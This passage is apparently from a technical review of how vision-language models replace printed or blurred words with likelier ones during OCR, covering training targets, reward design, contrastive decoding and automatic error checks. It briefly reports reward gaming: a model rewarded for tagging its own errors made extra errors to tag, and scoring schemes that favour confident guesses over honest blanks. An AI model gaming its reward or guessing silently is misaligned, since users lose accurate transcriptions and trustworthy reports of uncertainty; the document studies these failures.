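Zhang and colleagues also used Gemini to correct their recogniser's output without showing it the manuscript. This lowered the WER across the test cases from 17.8% to 11.9%. Three specialists in medieval documents examined the errors that remained in four lines from another roll. The recogniser had made ten errors, and only one was a wrong word that fitted the sentence. After correction, four errors remained, but three would mislead a reader. For example, Gemini had changed "ea" to "eam" where the recogniser was right and the manuscript is especially clear. Four lines are a tiny sample, but Gemini had no image, so its language prior must have caused the change.

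TrOCR had similar problems on the same rolls. It got fewer words wrong than the recogniser (16.3% against 17.8%) but more characters (6.9% against 6.0%), so its wrong words were further from the right ones. The specialists noticed that it often wrote a grammatical Latin word unrelated to the case.

Transcription errors often affect names. *An HTR-LLM Workflow for High-Accuracy Transcription and Analysis* (2025) reports that, in another set of English court records, a workflow combining handwriting recognition with a language model transcribed "Elryngton" as "Baryngton". The WER was only 6.2%. However, the reference was an abridged scholarly edition, and the paper acknowledges that some apparent errors may be better readings than the edition's.

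Dictionaries are also sensitive to these errors because they record the exact forms of words. *Vision-Enabled LLMs in Historical Lexicography* (2025) describes digitising Estonian-German dictionaries from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The model modernised spellings despite explicit instructions and replaced whole words, giving "päbstlich" for "papistisch" (papal) and "ausrennen" for "auftrennen" (to unravel).

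A plausible-looking error doesn't always come from a prior. In *Not All VLMs Can Do OCR*, a blog post about one page of a psychology article, a small Gemma 4 model read Thorndike's "law of effect" as "law of fit" and changed the citation "Gollwitzer & Bargh" to "Golliver & Bergh". The post suggests that the prior overrode the image, but a model's prior should favour the printed words, because "law of effect" is an established term in psychology and Thorndike's name stands just before it. The output isn't fluent either, as the full phrase reads "Thorndike did (1911) did in law of fit". The model also left out almost a third of the page.

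The page was a clean image made from a digital file, so damage to the paper can't explain Gemma's errors. Qwen2.5-VL transcribed the same image almost perfectly. Gemma may have received too little visual detail and filled the gaps badly, or the compressed version used in the post may have performed poorly. One run on one page isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What scans and rendered pages can each show

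Systems can rank differently on rendered pages than on real scans. Tesseract has the second-worst CER of the seven systems on the Greek scans, but the second-best on the clean, unscrambled pages that Karamolegkou and colleagues rendered for their scrambling test. Its Greek model was trained mostly on rendered text, which probably gave it an advantage on those pages. A library that chose software from the rendered pages alone could therefore choose badly, and it would learn little about how a system handles stains, printed notes or rows of dots.

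Real scans don't come with a record of how legible each word was, so a model's wrong word may be either a sensible guess at a smudge or a change to clearly printed text. A correct word may also be a guess. Test pages with misspelled words rule out that possibility.

Checking each error against the image removes some of this uncertainty. Pelgrom and Grahn (2025) did this in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, where two VLMs had to extract five items, such as the date, total and shop name, from 3,000 real Swedish receipts. They marked an answer as unsupported if it was clearly not a misreading of anything on the receipt. OpenAI's GPT-4o made 644 mistakes, of which 103 were unsupported. ARIA, which users can run themselves, made 4,858 mistakes, mostly by leaving items blank, and 129 of them were unsupported.

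These errors made up 16% of GPT-4o's mistakes and 3% of the other model's, but their rates across the roughly 15,000 items were close, at 0.7% and 0.9%. Both models are now old, and picking out items is a different task from transcribing a page.

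## What training targets teach

A VLM learns to transcribe by training on page images paired with transcriptions, called targets. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each target more probable. If the targets give complete words where the page shows only a smudge, the model learns to output complete words for smudges. It learns to copy misspellings only if the training pages contain some and the targets preserve them.

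### How next-token training rewards a guess

For an image v, a prompt q and a target of n tokens, training reduces the loss

loss = −Σ from i = 1 to n of log P(yᵢ | v, q, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

A target token adds little to the loss if the model gave it a high probability, and a lot if the probability was low. The formula has no term for whether the image shows the word.

Of the 100 equally blurred register entries, 70 are Smith and 30 are Smyth. If the transcribers knew the families and wrote every name in full, the loss is lowest when the model gives Smith a probability of 70% and Smyth 30%. Those probabilities are accurate, but greedy decoding outputs Smith every time, and the text doesn't show the 30% chance of Smyth. The model also learns to give "[illegible]" a probability near zero, because the transcribers never wrote it.

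Marking a few entries as illegible in the targets wouldn't change this. If the transcribers had marked 20 of the 100 entries as illegible and labeled the rest Smith or Smyth in the same proportions as before, the model would learn probabilities of 56% for Smith, 24% for Smyth and 20% for illegible, and would still output Smith. They would have to mark at least 42 entries as illegible before that became the most probable output.

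On clear pages, most words are predictable, so training does little to make the model check the letters. If the next token is 99% probable from the preceding text alone, ignoring the image adds only 0.01 to the loss. If the page has a misspelling that is only 0.1% probable from the preceding text, ignoring the image adds 6.9, almost 700 times as much. Misspellings copied faithfully into the training target therefore strongly train the model to use the image, but edited prose contains very few.

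### When guessing pays

Developers often follow this training with reinforcement learning. The model generates several transcriptions of the same page, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Suppose the program gives 1 point for a correct word, 0 for a blank and −c for a wrong word. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × c

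which is above zero when p is greater than c / (1 + c).

| Penalty c for a wrong word | Guessing pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 7/3 | 70% |
| 9 | 90% |

For the blurred entries, "Smith" has a 70% chance of being right, so the model should leave a blank only if the penalty for a wrong guess is above 7/3. With no penalty, any guess that could be right scores higher on average than a blank. Guessing "Smith" would average 0.7 points and a blank would get 0, so training would make a blank less probable each time the model left one.

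WER gives no extra penalty for guessing, since a wrong word and a missing word each count as one error. CER favours guessing even more. If the page says "Smyth", the output "Smith" counts as one edit, leaving the name out counts as five, and writing "[illegible]" counts as eleven. A developer who uses CER as the reward therefore penalises the honest mark eleven times as heavily as the wrong name.

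In *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute fluent errors on damaged pages to this kind of incentive. They argue that the later stages of training emphasise accuracy, which encourages models to guess even when uncertain. But the threshold applies only to words the model can't read with confidence, so it doesn't explain why a model would change a clearly printed "prbolem". The predictability of the training text is a better explanation for that error.

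### Where the targets come from

Human transcribers often know more than the scan shows. They may have the original paper, a second copy or long experience of the clerk's handwriting, so their transcription can include words that no model could read from the image. Editors also modernise spelling, and a model trained on an edition that prints "Ancient" for "Antient" is directly taught to rewrite the text.

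Pages rendered from digital text avoid both problems because the same file produces the image and the target. But if the file contains ordinary prose, a model that relies on its language prior will rarely be wrong.

The cheapest way to get training targets for scanned or downloaded pages is to have another VLM, the teacher, transcribe them. A smaller model, the student, is then trained to reproduce those transcriptions. If a page contains "prbolem" and the teacher transcribes it as "problem", the loss penalises the student for copying the page correctly.

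Three transcription models with published training methods depend heavily on teacher models. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) describes the first olmOCR, *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) describes its successor, and *LightOnOCR* (Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin, 2026) describes LightOnOCR-2.

| Model | Starting point | Labelled pages | Main teacher | Reinforcement learning |
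|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR | Qwen2-VL-7B | 266,135 | GPT-4o | None |
| olmOCR 2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 267,962 | GPT-4.1 | Pass/fail tests on 2,186 synthetic pages |
| LightOnOCR-2 | Mistral's vision encoder and the Qwen3 language model | 43 million | Qwen3-VL-235B | Similar tests, with extra checks for loops and formulas |

Poznanski and colleagues found that when GPT-4o, their teacher model, received only the page image, it tended to complete unfinished sentences and to invent text where the image was ambiguous. They added text from the PDF file and the position of each block to the prompt, and report significantly fewer hallucinations. This would help less on the 16,803 pages from scanned books, where any text in the file would itself have come from OCR.

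The student model, olmOCR, also received smaller page images than GPT-4o, 1,024 pixels long instead of 2,048. On an 11-inch page, that reduces 9-point type from about 23 pixels high to 12. Where GPT-4o could read a word that was illegible at the smaller size, the target trained olmOCR to guess. The student also received text from the PDF file, which would have supplied some of those words.

LightOnOCR-2's training has a similar effect. Taghadouini and colleagues altered about 22% of the page images, for instance by thickening, thinning or distorting the letters, but kept the complete transcription as the target. This prepares a model for bad scans, but it also rewards the model for filling in any letters the alterations hide, although most of the alterations were moderate.

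The teacher model used by Taghadouini and colleagues may also have corrected some misspellings. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller model from the same family, and found that when it misread a scrambled word, it wrote the original word 31% of the time. Taghadouini and colleagues filter out loops, duplicates and broken formulas, but these filters can't catch a plausible wrong word. It is unknown how many corrections reached the training set.

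### Pass/fail tests and blank pages

To train olmOCR 2 with reinforcement learning, Poznanski and colleagues needed pages with reliable answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4 recreate real pages as HTML, then rendered the HTML as images and generated 30,381 tests from the same HTML. Some tests check that a phrase appears exactly, and others check table cells, formulas or reading order. The main reward is the share of a page's tests that the transcription passes, so passing four of six gives a reward of 0.67.

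This design prevents Claude's misreadings from becoming wrong targets, because the rendered page contains whatever Claude wrote. But if Claude corrects a typo from the real page, the typo is missing from both the rendered image and the target, so olmOCR 2 isn't trained to copy it.

The phrase tests also fail a phrase whether it has a wrong word, such as "Smith" for "Smyth", or a blank, so a guess can only help the score. This probably does little harm at this stage, since pages rendered from HTML should be clear enough that the model rarely needs to guess.

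During olmOCR's development, a bug in the data loader skipped every blank page, so the model was never trained to output nothing, and it hallucinated text when given a blank page. Poznanski and colleagues fixed the bug and retrained the model, but its overall score on their benchmark was 78.5 both before and after, so the problem was not visible in that score. Taghadouini and colleagues included blank pages in LightOnOCR-2's training, with an empty string as the target, to reduce loops and hallucinations.

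Training on blank pages teaches a model to output nothing when there is no text, which is different from reporting that it can't read the text. For example, olmOCR-2 never returned an empty output in the tests on 158 scripts, even for scripts it evidently couldn't read.

Targets can also teach a model to leave out legible text. olmOCR 2's tests reward leaving out headers, footers and page numbers, whereas LightOnOCR-2's reward including them. An archivist who needs the page numbers has to know which rule a model learned.

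### Training a model to leave gaps

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, changed the target itself, so that for an unreadable character the correct output is a gap. They blurred or covered parts of identity cards, receipts and similar documents, then divided the characters into three groups:

- Clear characters, which the model should transcribe normally.
- Partly hidden characters that a person could still recognise, which it should transcribe but mark as damaged.
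- Unreadable characters, which it should replace with a space.

In one example, damage hides the second digit of a carbohydrate value on a food label. An ordinary Qwen model outputs "54.1g", while the trained model writes the 5, a mark for the hidden digit, and then ".1g".

To decide what was unreadable, He and colleagues cropped out individual characters and had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B judge whether each was visible. People settled the disagreements. A cropped character has no context, so this procedure could label a letter unreadable even if the rest of the word left only one possibility.

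The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning. The reward combined three scores based on edit distance, one each for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final answer. They tested the trained model on KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of 400 questions.

The first version of the paper reports a gain of 22 percentage points over GPT-4o in what He and colleagues call hallucination-free accuracy. The later version reports about 28 points, from 30.2% to 58.1%. These figures are averages of the three scores, not the percentage of answers free of invented text.

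Part of the lead probably comes from the answer format, which required marks that the trained model had practised and GPT-4o hadn't. GPT-4o scores only 22.8% on the clear characters, which is implausibly low for a model that handles ordinary document questions well. The lead also depends on the competitor and the material. On the questions adapted from OCRBench, an existing test, the trained model scored 63.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1% without special training.

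Comparing different rewards for the same model avoids the problem of format:

| Training | Clear characters (%) | Unclear characters (%) | Final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 |
| Then reward for clear characters only | 50.6 | 44.2 | 53.3 |
| Then reward for final answer only | 51.1 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Then all three rewards | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 |

Rewarding only the clear characters reduced the score on unclear ones by 13 points. This is expected from the threshold, since that reward does not discourage wrong guesses at hidden characters. With all three rewards, the score on unclear characters rose above its level after fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from the worked examples, which brought the average to 52.2%, and reinforcement learning added about six points.

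All the damage in the test is simulated, and the training data included WildReceipt, which also supplied some of the test questions. The results for the 7- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models are identical in every column, so at least one row is probably a copying error, and the gain over the original model is uncertain. On three ordinary text-reading tests, the trained model scored within two points of the original model's 181 or 182. He et al. didn't test legible misspellings.

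### Training a model to mark doubtful words

Leaving a gap in a transcription discards a guess that might have been useful. Guan and colleagues' model instead transcribes everything and puts tags around the parts it predicts are unreliable. On Blur-OCR, their benchmark of degraded pages, the tags have an F1 of 0.685, and tagging doesn't reduce transcription accuracy.

According to Paper Notes, a site that summarises research papers, the tags should enclose the words that the model itself gets wrong, regardless of how legible the page is, so a blurred word that it can work out from context needs no tag. To produce the first training examples, the researchers ran an ordinary VLM on damaged pages, compared its output with the correct text and tagged its errors. Without this step, reinforcement learning failed almost completely, with an F1 of 0.009, because the model hardly ever produced tags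 that could earn a reward.

If e is the error rate and F measures how well the tags match the errors, the reward is

reward = (1 − e) + λ × e × F

apart from a factor that reduces the reward for tags when the output has the wrong length. Good tags recover some of the credit lost through errors. With λ = 1, perfect tags would recover all of it, and errors would cost nothing. When the researchers tried that setting, the model made extra errors that it could then tag, and its accuracy fell to 76.7%. They used λ = 0.9, so even a perfectly tagged error lowers the reward.

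According to the same summary, the final model transcribes 83.9% of words correctly and tags 62% of its errors. In 1,000 words it would make about 161 errors and tag 100 of them. The F1 implies that it would also tag about 31 correct words. A person who checked only the tagged words would check about 130 and find most of the errors, but would miss the other 61.

Such a model might leave the errors in the blurred register unmarked. If it tagged all 100 names, 70 of the tags would be on correct words. The researchers' version of F gives precision more weight than recall, so the model would probably score higher by leaving all 100 untagged. It would then transcribe the 30 Smyths as Smith again, without any warning. This score favors tagging words that are more likely wrong than right, but a historian looking for the Smyths would want a warning at a much lower level of doubt.

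Blur-OCR consists of artificially damaged text from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. A model that learned to tag errors on such pages may not tag the error when it confidently corrects a clearly printed typo. To learn to do so, it would need to have made that kind of error in training, with a target that preserved the typo.

### Does OCR training weaken the prior?

Training a VLM mainly to transcribe could weaken its language prior, or only teach it to produce cleaner transcriptions. *DianJin-OCR-R1* (2025), which presents a transcription model, suggests that VLMs output words that aren't in the image partly because they learned language patterns instead of learning to recognise the image carefully.

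In FaithC4, MinerU2.5-Pro and LightOnOCR-2 are fairly robust to altered words, while olmOCR-2 deteriorates more than most general-purpose models. Yet rewriting makes up a larger share of errors for LightOnOCR-2 (54%) and olmOCR-2 (59%) than for the other models.

Restorations make up a high share of LightOnOCR-2's errors mainly because it makes few other errors. By Lee and colleagues' counts, it restores about 11 of every 1,000 scrambled English words and misreads another 9 in other ways. The general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B restores about 12 and misreads another 27. OCR training may therefore have done more to improve LightOnOCR-2's reading of unfamiliar strings than to reduce its tendency to correct them.

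This comparison can't establish that, because the models differ in size and vision encoder. Comparing olmOCR-2 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it derives from, would be a better test, but Lee and colleagues didn't test Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The results also differ widely between specialised models: olmOCR-2 restores about 28 words per 1,000 and MinerU2.5-Pro about 2. The reason could be the training targets, the image resolution or the way each system divides up the page.

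The most direct evidence that targets matter comes from training on altered pages. When Wang, Huang and colleagues added such pages to the training data, the share of altered words that Qwen3.5-2B preserved on CHAOS-Bench rose from about 4% to 60%. Some of that gain may come from learning not to skip text. Even so, a two-billion-parameter model can evidently learn to copy many one-letter misspellings, so the model's size alone probably doesn't explain the low score before training.

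## Decoding methods that weaken the language prior

Retraining a VLM requires altered pages, computing time and access to its weights. Decoding methods leave the weights unchanged and adjust how the software picks each token or how the model combines its internal signals as it generates text.

### Subtracting the score without the page

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice at every step, once with the page image and once with the image spoiled or removed. A token that scores well both times probably owes its score to the language prior, so the software subtracts part of the second score from the first. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) spoils the image with random noise, and M3ID removes it. Karamolegkou and colleagues give the formulas as

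VCD: score(y) = (1 + α) × ℓ(y | clean image) − α × ℓ(y | noised image)

M3ID: score(y) = (1 + w) × ℓ(y | image) − w × ℓ(y | no image), where w = min(α, e^(γt) − 1)

Here ℓ can be read as the log-probability of token y given the prompt and the text so far, and t is the position in the output. The weight w starts near zero and grows to a cap of α. M3ID's score is the ordinary log-probability plus w times the image gain.

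Suppose a page has the typo "prbolem". The model can begin with the single token "problem" or with the fragment "pr". In this invented example, w is 0.5:

| First token | With image | Without image | M3ID score |
|---|---|---|---|
| problem | 60% | 40% | 1.5 × (−0.51) − 0.5 × (−0.92) = −0.31 |
| pr | 30% | 1% | 1.5 × (−1.20) − 0.5 × (−4.61) = +0.50 |

Greedy decoding would output "problem". M3ID outputs "pr", because the image makes "pr" 30 times as probable but makes "problem" only 1.5 times as probable. To finish transcribing "prbolem", M3ID must then choose the correct fragment three more times, for "b", "ol" and "em".

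Subtraction can also give a nonsense token the highest score. Under VCD with α = 1, a stray symbol with a probability of 0.1% on the clean page and 0.000001% on the noised one would outscore both tokens in the table. VCD therefore discards every token whose probability on the clean page is below a fraction β of the top token's. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is 6%, which removes the symbol and keeps "pr". But if the model gave "problem" 95% and "pr" 3%, the rule would remove "pr" too, and VCD could not transcribe the misspelling.

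### Mixed results in Greek and Arabic

Karamolegkou and colleagues tried both methods on their real Greek and Arabic scans, along with two simpler remedies that the next sections explain. The table gives the change in median CER, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Language and method | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B | olmOCR-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
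| Greek, VCD | +0.25 | +0.13 | +1.31* |
| Greek, M3ID | −1.06* | −1.73* | +2.30 |
| Greek, one script only | +74.7* | +62.1* | +57.5* |
| Greek, text-only correction | −0.28* | −0.02 | +0.13 |
| Arabic, VCD | −2.95* | −0.50* | +0.55 |
| Arabic, M3ID | +7.76* | +2.91* | not reported |
| Arabic, one script only | +0.09* | +0.11* | −0.19 |
| Arabic, text-only correction | +0.87 | +2.38* | +2.29* |

M3ID improves the two general-purpose Qwen models' transcriptions in Greek but makes them worse in Arabic. VCD improves these models' transcriptions only in Arabic. Neither method helps olmOCR-2, and VCD makes its output worse on 79 of the 90 Greek pages.

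M3ID's gains in Greek may not hold against ordinary decoding. To prevent loops, Karamolegkou and colleagues barred the models from repeating any sequence of three tokens, in both the M3ID run and the baseline run. A long Greek word can take three tokens or more, so this rule can stop a model from writing the same word twice on a page. M3ID's gains may partly come from reducing the damage this rule caused. The p-values are also not adjusted for multiple comparisons, although the full trial made 49.

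The reversal between languages is hard to explain. M3ID rewards tokens with a high image gain. In Arabic, the Qwen models' correct tokens had a higher median gain than their wrong words, so M3ID should have helped. In Greek, the wrong words had the higher median gain, yet M3ID helped. However, these medians cover only the tokens the models output, while M3ID's effect depends on how the right token compares with the wrong one at the same position.

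The trial also can't show whether either method reduces rewriting. Most words on a real scan are ones that a language prior makes likely, so a method could preserve more misspellings and still raise the CER. Running the same methods on the scrambled pages would have tested for rewriting directly.

### Allowing only one script

Another remedy is to restrict the output to the target script. At each decoding step, Karamolegkou and colleagues blocked every token containing other characters, except punctuation and spaces. They also blocked digits, because the models might otherwise copy page numbers or get stuck in loops.

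In Greek, this ruined the output of four of the five VLMs, raising their median CER by 57 to 75 points, while DeepSeek-OCR's rose by 12. In Arabic, DeepSeek-OCR's CER rose by 79 points, and the other four models' CER changed by less than 0.2 points.

The size of the remaining vocabulary may explain part of this. Qwen3-VL-2B keeps 4,197 tokens for Arabic but only 769 for Greek. DeepSeek-OCR doesn't fit that explanation, since it keeps 3,426 tokens for Arabic and 862 for Greek but fails in Arabic. Another possible cause is that Greek editions often have notes in Latin. A model that can no longer write them has to output some permitted token instead, and that token then becomes input for the rest of the page.

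Blocking other scripts could not have helped much in any case, because Latin letters in place of Greek ones make up at most 3.5% of any VLM's errors on the Greek scans, and the equivalent figure for Arabic is at most 0.2%. It also does not prevent a wrong word in the right script.

The same trial included a rule that rejected outputs much longer than the reference transcription. The rule did not improve any system's median CER, even though it used the reference length, which a real user wouldn't know. But the median is a poor measure of such a rule, because runaway outputs are rare and mainly affect the mean.

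### Correcting the text afterwards

Karamolegkou and colleagues tested text-only correction by giving Qwen3-VL-8B each finished transcription and three examples, but not the image. In Greek, this significantly improved four of the seven systems, with the largest drop in error, 0.90 points, for Tesseract. In Arabic, it significantly harmed six of the seven. Error rose most, by 4.50 points, for Kraken, the most accurate system in Arabic. Correction improved 185 of Kraken's lines and worsened 2,298.

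The corrector works like the noisy-channel spelling programs, and its only evidence is the transcription. It can turn "bumed" into "burned", but it has no evidence of an error in "He buried the letters", because that sentence makes sense. If the first system correctly copied a printed "prbolem", the corrector will probably change it to "problem".

A lower CER after correction therefore shows that some errors could be corrected by guessing from the surrounding text, not that the result depends more on the page. The procedure adds a second language prior on top of any the first system had. The same problem appeared in the English court rolls, where Gemini's corrections lowered the word error rate but left errors that were more likely to mislead a reader.

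It isn't clear why the results for Arabic were so much worse. Kraken's output had few errors left to fix, but Tesseract's had many and still got worse, so the accuracy of the initial OCR can't be the whole reason. The corrector was given about ten words at a time in Arabic, compared with a full page in Greek, so it may have had too little context. It may also handle the spelling in these Arabic books poorly.

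### Using an earlier layer

The decoder's last layer normally determines the next token. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) looked for earlier layers that favour the printed text more than the last layer does. They studied text in photographs, such as signs and labels. When they changed a sign from "PULL" to "PULLa", for example, models still answered "PULL".

Their benchmark, TextHalu-Bench, has 1,730 samples from existing photo collections, chosen to include isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. In one task a model lists the words in an image, and in the other it picks an answer from a few options that may include look-alikes. The score is the average F1 of the two tasks. People score 96.8, GPT-4o 45.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.2. These models are now old. The photographs also include faint, partly hidden and oddly shaped text, so the gap between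 people and models doesn't measure rewriting alone.

To compare layers, Liu and colleagues found the first token at which a model's answer departed from the correct one. They then applied the model's output step to each layer, as if that layer were the last, and calculated

tendency = P(wrong token) / [P(wrong token) + P(correct token)]

The correct token scored higher in some middle layers than in the final layer. Layers that gave a larger share of their image attention to the region with the text had a weaker tendency towards the wrong token, with rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.80 for two models on three benchmarks.

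Liu and colleagues suggest that the relationship is causal, but the correlation can't establish this because both quantities could change with depth for unrelated reasons. The output step is also trained to work on the last layer, so the probabilities it gives for earlier layers are rough.

Their remedy has two parts, and neither needs training:

- ZoomText estimates where the text is. It takes the 128 vision tokens that receive the most attention from the question in the last layer, then drops those whose attention pattern has changed little since the first layer, on the assumption that they are background.
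- Grounded Layer Correction picks the layer that gives this region the most attention and mixes its output into that of the last layer, in a ratio of 10% to 90%.

| Model | TextHalu-Bench before | After | ST-VQA before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.3 | 53.8 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| Mini-Monkey | 46.5 | 50.6 | 66.7 | 70.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 27.9 | 28.5 | 65.1 | 65.2 |

ST-VQA consists of questions about ordinary text in photographs, so its scores show that the method didn't harm performance on meaningful words. LLaVA-NeXT barely improved. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its weak text reading. Mixing in an earlier layer doesn't help if no layer has captured the letters.

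Finding the text precisely seems to matter little. Replacing ZoomText with a separate text detector lowered Mini-Monkey's score from 50.6 to 50.4, and removing ZoomText's second step instead lowered it to 49.8. The choice of layer does matter. Randomly chosen middle layers also reduced errors on unusual strings, but they lowered scores on ordinary text.

Larger shares of the earlier layer, such as 60% or 80%, tended to help the models spot text but made them worse at answering questions about it. The 10% setting came from trying five values on the same benchmarks used for the reported results, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

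Two alternatives raised Mini-Monkey's score on TextHalu-Bench by less. Asking the model to check its answer against the image added 0.3 points, and fine-tuning it on about 10,000 images with edited text added 1.0. The gain from fine-tuning is much smaller than Wang and colleagues got from training on altered document pages, but the models, training methods and tests all differ.

### Familiar passages and fading attention

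The language prior is especially strong for well-known passages, because the model may have memorised them. *PAR* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GlitchText, a set of test images made from such passages. Each image shows Chinese or English text on a plain background, with deliberate errors that a model will miss if it recites the original from memory.

Yao and colleagues found that the models relied less on the image as the output grew longer. Part of this decline may be reasonable, since a longer output gives the decoder more text to predict from, and its predictions would usually be right for an unaltered passage. The decline becomes a problem when the text on the page differs from the original passage.

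M3ID's growing weight seems suited to this kind of decline. But with the settings used in the Greek and Arabic trial (γ = 0.02 and a cap of 0.5), the weight stops growing after about 20 tokens, too early to match a decline over a whole page.

Yao and colleagues propose a remedy called PAR, which changes the model's internal calculations in two ways as it writes. Decoders of this type track word order by rotating each token's vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. PAR adds structured noise to these angles, which presumably makes it harder for the model to continue a memorised sequence. PAR also detects when the language prior is overconfident and shifts attention back to the important parts of the image.

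Yao and colleagues report that PAR reduces CER by 12%, with the clearest benefits on long outputs, while maintaining performance on standard benchmarks. If the 12% is relative, a CER of 10% would fall to 8.8%, so most errors would remain.

Some tokens, called sinks, attract a lot of attention but contribute little information. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) report that redistributing the sinks' values within the attention heads that handle text in images improved performance.

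GlitchText also helps to interpret the very low scores on CHAOS-Bench, the benchmark of academic pages with a few altered letters. Wang and colleagues tested the same two small models on both:

| Model | GlitchText, errors identified (%) | GlitchText, errors corrected (%) | CHAOS-Bench, altered words preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 76.5 | 14.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 83.9 | 8.3 | 2.4 |

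Both models corrected fewer than one error in six, even though memorised passages should make rewriting more likely. The scoring rules and the kinds of error differ, but the gap is so large that the dense pages of CHAOS-Bench probably cause many of its losses through problems other than rewriting, such as skipped text.

Wang and colleagues' best training method lowered Qwen3.5-2B's correction rate from 14.9% to 3.4%. They didn't compare it with PAR, so their results can't show whether a change in decoding could lower the rate as much.

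### Decoders that don't write left to right

The language prior may get its influence from left-to-right writing. Diffusion decoders don't have to write in that order. One common type starts with every position masked and fills in several at a time, often beginning with those it predicts with the highest confidence. If left-to-right writing were the problem, such decoders should copy a misspelling like "prbolem" more faithfully.

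There are good reasons to doubt that diffusion decoding weakens the language prior. A decoder that can use the text on both sides of a gap has more context for guessing than one that uses only the text on the left. If it fills in the confident positions first, predictable words may also become context for the doubtful ones. And a diffusion decoder trained on large amounts of ordinary text will learn which words are common, whatever order it generates them in.

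PARSeq, a recogniser for single words in photographs, offers a small piece of evidence. *Scene Text Recognition with Permuted Autoregressive Sequence Models* (2022) trained it to predict a word's characters in many different orders. The version in the published examples still decodes autoregressively, but it learned in training to use letters on either side of a missing one. When one character was hidden in a low-resolution word, only PARSeq, of five recognisers, inferred it correctly. On a "Chevron" sign with the last two letters partly covered, only PARSeq detected both letters and got the o right.

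These are a few selected images, none with a misspelling, but they show that training on other orders can coincide with more successful guessing from context. A diffusion decoder that fills in text over several steps still uses its own output as input, unlike a traditional recogniser.

A fair test would attach both kinds of decoder to the same vision encoder, train them on the same pages and compare how often they restore scrambled words. Comparing two finished products would mix the effect of decoding order with the effects of different training data and image resolution.

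### Computing costs and blurred text

Contrastive decoding needs a second pass through the model for every token, which roughly doubles the computation needed to generate text. M3ID's second pass takes less computation than VCD's because it has no vision tokens to process. Both methods need the scores of all candidate tokens at each step. The software that Karamolegkou and colleagues used for their main experiments didn't provide access to these scores, so they ran their contrastive decoding trials in a different library. People who use a VLM through a commercial service usually can't apply such methods.

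ZoomText and Grounded Layer Correction add most of their extra time before the first output token. In Liu and colleagues' test, they raised total time from 1.67 to 2.23, about a third, while asking the model to check its own answer raised it to 4.00. The answers in this test were short, so the initial delay would be a smaller part of the total on a full page.

The cost in accuracy appears when the page is hard to read. In the parish register, the blurred image favours Smyth by 3 to 1 and the prior favours Smith by 7 to 1. Suppose a model weighs the two correctly, and that its predictions without the image match the true prior. Contrastive decoding with weight w then has the same effect as reducing the prior's weight λ from 1 to 1/(1 + w):

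| w | λ | A prior of 7 to 1 counts as | Output for the blurred entries | Errors in 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 to 1 | Smith | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 to 1 | Smith | 30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.6 to 1 | Smyth | 70 |

At w = 1, the image outweighs the reduced prior, and the model transcribes all 100 entries as Smyth. VCD with α = 1 would have the same effect if the noise made the name completely unreadable.

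The same subtraction helps a model that relies too much on its prior. With λ = 2.5, the model's odds were about 130 to 81 for Smith even with the clear image. If its odds without the image are 7 to 1 for Smith, M3ID at w = 0.5 changes the odds for the clear image to about 1.3 to 1 for Smyth, the correct answer.

Whether contrastive decoding helps depends on how well the model already weighs the image for each word. A page can contain both a clear typo and a faded name. VCD applies the same weight to both, and M3ID varies its weight only with the position in the output, so neither formula accounts for how legible a word is.

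## Automatic error checks when the errors are real words

No training or decoding method removes every wrong word, and anyone transcribing a large collection still has to find the rest. Checking every page against its scan is slow, so libraries and companies use software to flag suspicious words or pages. The usual checks, which date from traditional OCR, are dictionary lookup, language-model scores for whole pages, and confidence scores for single characters. They are good at catching garbled text but much worse at catching a wrong word that fits its sentence.

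### Dictionary lookup

The simplest check looks up each word of the output in a word list and flags any that are missing. It catches "bumed" in the earlier example but passes "buried". The share of missing words also gives a rough score for a whole page, which helps a library decide which pages to scan or transcribe again.

Suppose that each type of system has made 1,000 misreadings with wrong letters. Given the shares of real words that Karamolegkou and colleagues found on real scans, a dictionary check would sort them as follows:

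| System | Arabic, flagged | Arabic, passed | Greek, flagged | Greek, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 781 | 219 | 829 | 171 |
| Tesseract | 657 | 343 | 788 | 212 |
| Five VLMs together | 555 | 445 | 728 | 272 |

The Arabic and Greek columns aren't directly comparable, because the Arabic list had 31,243 words from an outside source and the Greek list had 19,901 from the same collection as the test pages. A longer list would flag fewer correct words but also pass more misreadings.

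Rare but correct names cause false alarms. Suppose a VLM makes 20 misreadings on a page of the parish register and correctly copies 30 surnames that aren't on the list. At the Arabic rate, the check flags 11 of the misreadings and all 30 surnames. Someone has to look at 41 words to find 11 errors, and the other nine remain. If the list contains "Smith" but not "Smyth", a VLM that changes "Smyth" to "Smith" gets a better page score than one that copies it correctly.

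### Language-model scores

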